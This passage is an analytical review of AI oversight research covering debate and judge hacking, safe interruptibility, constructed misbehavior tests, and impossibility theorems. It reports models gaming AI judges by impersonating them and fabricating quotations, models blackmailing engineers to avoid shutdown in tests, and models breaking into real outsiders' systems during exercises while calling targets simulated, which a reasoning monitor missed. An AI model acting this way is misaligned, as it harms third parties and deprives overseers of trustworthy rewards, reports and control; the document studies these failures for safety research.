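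Collecting more judgments wouldn't average out a bias that so many people share, but a critic might help by supplying contrary evidence that these participants failed to find. Recchia and colleagues had tried a minimal version of this in a pilot with 192 people and an older model. People who chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, people who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, and the model alone was right 75% of the time. One argument per side is a weak form of debate, so the pilot provides little evidence about longer debates.

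### AI models as judges

People are too slow to judge most of the work that AI systems produce during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens. They expect current AI systems to provide the rewards for training the next generation, so the judge in a debate would be a weaker AI.

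Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges as well:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. The five larger models all ended up far more accurate than the people, although the paper's title contrasts humans with weaker AI models. These models' training data probably included the facts, so debate could add little.

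Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. When the assigned belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the judges were told both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), an earlier study on COVID-19 and climate claims, AI judges with assigned personas outperformed both human judges and AI judges without personas.

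Debate has worked best when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and the human judges were more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters, after an earlier attempt had found no significant gain. But debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text, so some of it probably comes from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from judges getting better at checking arguments.

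Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this advantage by showing the judge the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic puzzle, a copy of the model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic. The researchers measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

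| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, so the sizes of these effects depend partly on the prompt's wording. In the three successful pairs, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. This improvement is the more useful one for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat it.

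In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge verified solutions itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one, mostly summarizing the critic's remarks instead. These two conditions are a plausible explanation for the success, but there were only five pairs. Both conditions also correlate with general capability, and the data can't fully separate them from it.

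### Juries of judges

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that Carro and colleagues cite, shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. It argues that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

Human juries looked promising. Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into group votes weighted by confidence, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not help further, as their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

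AI juries gained less. Majority votes by seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 56.3% of the time, against 53.8% for three copies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the seven copies discussed the question, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority adopted it 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from five different models, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time, those in an incorrect minority adopted it 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the different models may not fully explain these results.

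Copies of one model make poor juries because they make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models on one test. Seven such judges are equivalent to at most about 1.05 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of judges. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independence would predict, as did Kohli's panel of nine models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no jury that significantly beat its best single member. Of 83 questions that one judging model had confidently answered wrongly in that study, a jury of three other models gave the same wrong answer to 82.

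*RoPoLL* proves that a single corrupted judge on a jury can distort an ordinary average of scores without limit, and proposes a way of combining scores that tolerates corruption of up to half the jury. This protects against a judge that breaks down or that an attacker controls, but it doesn't help on those 82 questions, where the majority was wrong.

### Training against a judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model trains on a task and receives an AI judge's verdicts as rewards. The model may learn to satisfy the judge without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the model exploits the judge.

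*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this with two small Qwen models and grade-school math problems. A judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of the smaller model's answers at the start and 91% by the end, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. So by the end, at least 66% of all answers were wrong but accepted. With the weakest judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Better judges limited the damage but still made mistakes. One accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

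Anyone who assumes that a judge is right on average has to specify which answers the average covers. A judge can be right about most of a model's answers before training and wrong about most of them afterwards, because training favors the answers that the judge misjudges. Testing the judge before training won't reveal this.

A debate opponent might counteract the effect by pointing out the errors that the judge would miss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in Google DeepMind's paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. Each round of debate training worked as follows:

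1. The model writes a solution.
2. A second copy of the model, the critic, sees the solution and argues that it is wrong.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest.

The baseline left out the critic. Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a third set of runs where right answers earned the reward directly:

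| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers. The gain of two percentage points was small, but the difference after accuracy peaked was more important. The baseline's accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising, whereas accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. On a task without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't have to be stopped at the right time is much safer to use.

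The baseline model used crude tricks, adding passages to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues didn't see the same tricks from the solver in debate training.

Slower learning may explain part of the benefit. For stability, debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so hacking might have taken longer to develop even if debate itself did nothing to prevent it. The experiment also covered only math problems with a checkable final answer. The judge and the debaters had similar designs and training data, which makes them a questionable substitute for a person overseeing a far more capable system.

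Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training had settled. They matched each version of the solver and the critic against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Both improved at first, but win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no clear sign that the two sides were cycling through the same strategies. The training went much better than Guan and Hou's, and it used far larger models. Stable win rates don't show that the players were near their best strategies, though. In a separate experiment, a critic trained on the right answers learned to classify solutions accurately, an ability that the judge's rewards had not fully brought out. Teaching a critic to convince the judge of the truth was much slower.

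### Critics that hack the judge

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Capping critiques at 150 words prevented this, though it may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

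Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the problems were too easy, since the model could already solve most of them before training.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training with less compute by generating up to 20 answers and keeping the one the judge rated highest. They found that this lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, but not when a critic was added. They used only ten programming questions, and the small gains in accuracy from optimizing with a critic were not statistically significant.

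### Gains that the theorems do not explain

In the theorems, the honest debater leads the judge to a point where the truth is easy to check. The DeepMind critic was not much like that debater. It found real gaps in solutions, but it also quibbled over wording and insisted in capital letters that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when instructed to confirm correct ones.

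The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. In one test, the researchers also instructed both players to mislead this judge. The solver soon ignored the instruction, but the critic kept fabricating errors and the judge's verdicts got worse. Even so, the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate training with the weakened judge. So the solver could improve even with a dishonest critic and an easily fooled judge. No debate theorem covers these conditions.

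Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a highly motivated lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt, and after training they keep only the solver's first answer. They need the solver to be accurate, and a hostile critic may discourage careless solutions even if many of its objections are false. This design is reasonable, but it differs from the one in the 2023 theorem, where users rely on the verdict and an honest critic protects it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep one premise from the theory, that both AIs try as hard as they can to win, but two AIs that were already misaligned could instead collude to fool the judge.

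Long exchanges also helped less than one would expect from the 2018 argument, in which each round narrows the dispute. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and that rebuttals made no measurable difference to the verdicts. In the DeepMind experiment, a rebuttal from the solver helped only when the judge had been weakened. Neither study used problems too long for a judge to read in full, where narrowing the dispute should matter most.

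Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge's performance stable, or why accuracy leveled off below what training on correct answers achieved. They guess that a judge who stays accurate for longer lets the model keep learning mathematics instead of persuasion. That may be right, but it is a hypothesis about training, which none of the theorems describe.

This limits how far the results extend. If the gains came from the mechanism in the theorems, one could expect them on any task that met the premises, including untested ones. Without that link, the evidence supports debate mainly on problems like the ones tested, with similar judges and limits on the critic. Research plans and value judgments, for which developers most want better oversight, have no answer key, and a false but persuasive objection may be harder to recognize there than in a math problem.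 For tasks where some answers can be checked, Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring, before debate is used, whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does alone and whether the judge verifies what the critic tells it.

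## Results from toy environments and simulated tests

The debate experiments used short problems with known answers so that researchers could tell who was right. Toy environments, which isolate a single behavior, are simpler still. A result from a toy environment carries over to a real system only if the parts left out would not have changed it. Evaluators of current AI models also use constructed settings, usually simulated offices or computer networks. These look far more realistic than a toy environment such as a grid of squares, but their results carry over only under the same condition.

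### A robot that learns to avoid its off switch

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns 1 for each box it carries in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to switch it off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, fetching boxes earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider fetching more important.

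Unlike the AI in the off-switch game, this robot has no model of people, and it comes to avoid the switch only because the interruptions affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to have an interruption temporarily replace the robot's own choice of action, so that it doesn't appear to be part of the task. The chance that the robot takes action a is then

θ × I × (chance that the interruption calls for a) + (1 − θ × I) × (chance that the robot would choose a),

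where I is 1 if the operator has pressed the button and 0 if not, and θ is the chance that a press takes effect.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if its own choices eventually become as good as those of an ideal agent that expects no more interruptions. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek the button. The definition also requires θ to approach 1, so that in the long run the button almost always works.

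Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s. When an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the method moves the estimate toward

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where γ discounts later rewards and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′. The estimate assumes that the best action will come next. If an interruption then forces a worse action, the estimate doesn't change.

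A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the best course of action is worth 2 without interruptions, and an alternative that the operator never interrupts is worth 1.8. If presses take effect at least half the time, the value of the first course falls below 1.75, and Sarsa learns to prefer the alternative. A small change fixes this by having Sarsa update its table with an action that the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

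### Exploring forever

The proof for Q-learning has three steps:

1. The robot tries every action in every state infinitely often.
2. By a standard theorem, its estimates then converge to the true values, even if someone keeps interrupting it.
3. The robot explores less and less and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate, so its own choices become optimal.

The first step requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a button that sometimes fails. If every press worked, the robot might never try some actions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is enough, for example, for the robot to act at random with probability 1/√n and ignore the button with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state. Both probabilities fall to 1% by the 10,000th visit.

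Exploration on this schedule never stops, but it becomes extremely slow. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions in a state where the operator always presses the button. In a million visits to that state, it would randomly try each action without interruption about 1.4 times on average.

Orseau and Armstrong give stopping a robot at the edge of a cliff as one use for an interruption. But a robot that falls off cannot return to the top, so the premise that every state is reachable from every other is false in this case. Trying every action infinitely often would also mean stepping off the edge repeatedly. Designers could put up a fence or remove the dangerous action, but they would first have to know which mistakes are irreversible.

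Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that the usual convergence guarantees don't carry over to environments with unrecoverable mistakes. For these environments, they prove a weaker result about an ideal agent that no computer could run. The agent explores in random bursts and ignores the button at step t with probability 1/log(t + 1), which is still about 7% at the millionth step.

The weaker guarantee compares the agent with an optimal one that starts from the same situation. Once the robot is wrecked at the bottom of the cliff, an optimal agent couldn't achieve anything either, so the robot meets the standard. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the accident that the button was meant to prevent.

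The results also assume that the agent's reward function is correct. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly instead of keeping a table of values, can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models, so the theorem does not cover those models.

More recent work uses the word "interruptible" for other properties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that it can't tamper with. Such mechanisms don't depend on the agent's learned goals. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models on web tasks in which the user changed the request partway through. Even capable models often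 kept acting on outdated assumptions, so a model with no incentive to avoid interruptions could still handle them badly.

### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests in which language models faced fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team as saying the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Such a test can show that a model is capable of a behavior, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

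Anthropic later used the same tests to study how far safety training carries over. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained the older model Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples. They then measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
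| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI's ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last set looks least like the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on it matched the best result from test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth of the data. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why.

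Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in these audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. A low score on the blackmail test is some evidence of good behavior in general before such training, but afterwards it may reflect only familiarity with the test.

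Released models provide some evidence of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

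Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem to a similar failure of transfer. Nearly all safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for chatbots but did not carry over well to agents that could send emails and run software. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

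Training on material that did not resemble the test also improved behavior on it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That rate is still high, though the researchers expect more documents to reduce it further. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further training.

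These results make a good case for teaching principles, but most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why the methods work. The audits were also constructed tests, so they can show that good behavior carries over from one artificial setting to another, but they can't establish that it carries over to real use.

### Exercises that were not sealed off

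Evaluators measure a model's cybersecurity abilities by asking it to break into a fictional target. They rely on the exercise being sealed off from the outside world, both to prevent harm and to interpret the results. The attack they asked for would be a serious failure if the model carried it out on a real company.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models then broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

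Isolation can also fail in less dramatic ways. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the institute placed an AI agent in a sealed test environment in April 2026. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out which organization was running the test and inferred the identity of one of the people operating it.

When Anthropic reported the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. On this account, the models had applied instructions suited to a sealed exercise in an environment that wasn't sealed. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said about them. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were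 reckless about possible harm.

The main evidence for the new explanation comes from rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents, after changing the information they saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real made Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system.

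Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it attacked much less often. In one run, an unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realized its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. A single good outcome can be luck, which is a reason to repeat a test many times before relying on it.

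Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe. None had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built such a test. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far these figures apply to the real world.

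Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's false reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior.

### Telling the model that the target is real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then standard in its tests. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most severe case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had no connection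 with the test. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the maintainer as a fictional character. If it attacked only because of this mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation with no connection to the internet:

1. They took a summary of the model's work up to the point just before the attack.
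2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns and recorded whether it attacked.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but its behavior didn't change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred one.

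Six of the seven models tested, from two companies, often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. They suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not check this without details of the training.

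An evaluator who only interviewed these models would have judged them much safer than they were. This is consistent with the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, in which models that behaved well in chats did not always behave well when using tools.

The models' written reasoning did not settle why they attacked. Depending on the model, it mentioned possible harm in only 11% to 57% of runs with an attack. The researchers also listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer. One was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant proved the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had been honestly confused, they would probably have made some errors in the other direction.

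Because these follow-up tests were simulations, a model might have attacked after correctly recognizing that nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior in simulations as important evidence, even when a model says it is in one. That seems right for this kind of behavior, since Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation while attacking real people. But the rate of misbehavior measured in a simulation may differ from the rate elsewhere.

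Good behavior in a simulation is harder to interpret, since a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model, produced no attacks for the researchers to analyze, but they think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results.

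### An alarming result that did not hold up

Constructed settings can also make models look worse than they would be in practice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper, reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, could make models better at convincing people without making them right more often. In RLHF, developers train a model to earn high ratings, usually from a reward model, a second model that imitates human raters. The paper presented the misleading behavior as an unintended result of ordinary training.

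While trying to build on this work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In one of the two tasks, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. But the code cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of examples the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could reward arguments only for how convincing they sounded.

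When Chandna and colleagues reran the original experiment, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then gave both models enough of the story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out which repair mattered, they removed the restored text but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near the level of random guessing, so the full stories were essential for learning the right answers. However, they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while rewards rose. The new language model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore have removed this effect. This doesn't fit the claim in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible, but it suggests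 that the original result was fragile.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that the limited information was part of the design and reflected realistic human evaluation. Their first author pointed out that the human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* couldn't read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help in assessing the arguments, and that the 2025 paper never mentioned the restriction.

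Withholding the story from the reward model is reasonable, because real overseers often can't check everything. That reason doesn't justify withholding it from the model being trained. A model that can't find the right answer can't honestly earn a better score, so the experiment can't show whether training would favor persuasion over accuracy when both were possible.

The re-examination was also limited. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one version of one task, partly because each run occupied eight specialized processors for about three days. In the other task, which involved programming, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the training. They also did not repeat the study's tests with human evaluators.

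Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. In Wang's experiments with math problems, models learned to exploit an AI judge even though they could see the whole problem. Chandna and colleagues doubt only that the 2025 results show how strong the effect is in ordinary training, where developers would normally give both models the text they need.

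## Impossibility theorems and whether they bind real systems

Researchers have also proved negative results about AI safety, for example that no fixed set of tests can guarantee that an AI is safe. These proofs are about idealized models too, so they apply to a real system only if it meets their premises. Most of them show that for any set of tests, or any list of methods for making AI safe, some possible system defeats it. "Possible" means only that someone could write the system down. People may never want to build it, and training may never produce it.

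### Systems that fail only where nobody looks

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, and supports this with a series of theorems. One of them states that for any finite set of tests, some AI passes every test and still causes a catastrophe on an untested input. The proof is short:

1. The tests cover finitely many inputs, and the AI can receive infinitely many (or at least far more than anyone can test).
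2. Pick an input x* that no test covers.
3. Define an AI that acts safely on every input except x*, where it does something catastrophic.

The theorem is correct, but it also applies to pocket calculators. A calculator could multiply every tested pair of numbers correctly and get one other pair wrong. People still trust calculators because nothing in how they are made singles out the untested pairs. Ordinary training likewise gives a model no information about which inputs the testers will skip.

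*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves a similar theorem about an AI that keeps rewriting its own code. A checker inspects finitely many inputs at each stage and approves any version that handles them correctly. For every such checker, some sequence of versions passes every inspection even though every version is unsafe. In the proof, each version behaves correctly on the inputs due for inspection and wrongly on all others, so whoever builds the versions has to know in advance which inputs will be inspected at each stage.

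Testers who drew their inputs at random after the system was finished would probably catch such a version at once. They would probably miss Yao's single bad input but would still learn something about how often the system fails. A model that misbehaves on one in 1,000 of the inputs that users send has only a 0.7% chance of passing 5,000 random tests. This is an average-case result, which concerns typical inputs rather than the worst one, and it holds only while real use resembles the tests. Rarer failures also require more tests. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

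A system much like Yao's can also arise for reasons unrelated to the theorem. An attacker can plant a backdoor, as Zombori and colleagues did in a digit-reading network. Some current models can recognize tests, and such a model could behave well in all of them without knowing the particular inputs. These are good reasons to worry about finite tests, but they come from experiments on particular systems.

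### Checking every possible program

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, show that no program can decide, for every AI, whether its outputs will always be acceptable. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that covers nearly every question about what programs do. Their informal proof goes as follows:

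1. Suppose a verifier could read any program's code and always answer correctly whether the program was aligned.
2. Write a program that contains the verifier and runs it on the program's own code.
3. If the verifier answers "aligned", the program does something unacceptable. If it answers "misaligned", the program behaves perfectly.
4. The verifier is wrong about this program either way, so no such verifier exists.

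A developer who wanted a useful AI would have no reason to build this program. The theorem also does not rule out a verifier that classifies some programs correctly and returns "unknown" for the rest. Engineers who verify software already work within this limit. The developers of CompCert, for example, wrote a compiler they could prove correct instead of trying to check arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with systems built from parts that have proven properties.

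The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. With limited memory, the impossibility no longer holds in principle, because someone could check all 2^L possible inputs to a neural network that reads L bits. But this is impractical even for 300-bit inputs, which hold only about 37 characters of text, because 2^300 exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Yao addresses this practical difficulty with a theorem about finite systems. The proof turns any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a model that acts unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. The model is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs. Deciding this is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof also works if a small error rate is tolerated, but only a rate below 2^−m, because a single bad input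 has to count as a failure.

The proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m, where m is the input length in bits. According to Yao, this includes a tolerance of one in a billion for any sufficiently complex system. The reverse seems to be true, because 2^−m shrinks as systems become more complex. The proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion only for inputs of 29 bits or fewer, and a computer can easily test all 537 million inputs of 29 bits.

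### Lists of alignment techniques

Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, even an infinite one, there is a model that none of them can make safe. The proof describes a model that takes a number i and some data as input. The model runs technique i on another model that is known to be safe, computes what the resulting model would do with the data, and does the opposite.

The proof shows that the new model differs from the model that technique i produces when applied to the safe model. But the theorem is about the model that technique i produces when applied to the new model, which the proof never works out. The theorem is false as stated, because a technique could discard any model it receives and return one that always gives a safe default answer, which would leave no model unsafe.

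That technique is useless in practice, but Melo and colleagues describe a better one. A separate function, the judge, decides whether each output is acceptable, and the system replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. As long as the model always finishes computing, every final output is aligned by the judge's standard. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge, which would have to be a perfect overseer, so their positive result is as idealized as the negative ones.

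Gumbau Mezquita objects that guaranteeing a program finishes is not enough for a self-improving AI, which may turn into a system nobody has checked. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after an AI's next change to itself. This is a fair objection to a certificate issued once, but it has less force against a filter, which works with any model inside it as long as the model cannot alter the filter. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though the AI then loses some capacity to improve.

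Another of Yao's theorems covers only techniques that preserve a model's capability. The model in this proof contains a trap controlled by a secret cryptographic key, and Yao argues that checking the treated model would require breaking the cryptography. But about half of all inputs set off the trap. If a technique left it in place, ten random inputs would all miss it only about once in a thousand tries. The proof sketch therefore doesn't establish that the check is hard.

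### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

A lower bound is a milder negative result that states the minimum effort a task requires. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves lower bounds on the communication that people and AIs need to agree. The model has N agents and M objectives, each of which gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which situation they are in, send one another messages such as their current estimates of the score, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They agree when, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

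Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communicating needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. The idealization strengthens this result. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so they could do anything that real people and AIs could do. Real agents facing the same objectives and beliefs could not manage with fewer bits.

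The lower bound on how much agents must communicate to agree is small unless there are very many agents or objectives. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, but if that factor is 1, ten agents who want to agree on 1,000 objectives to within 0.01 need about 664,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. That would follow if people had an astronomical number of separate values, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

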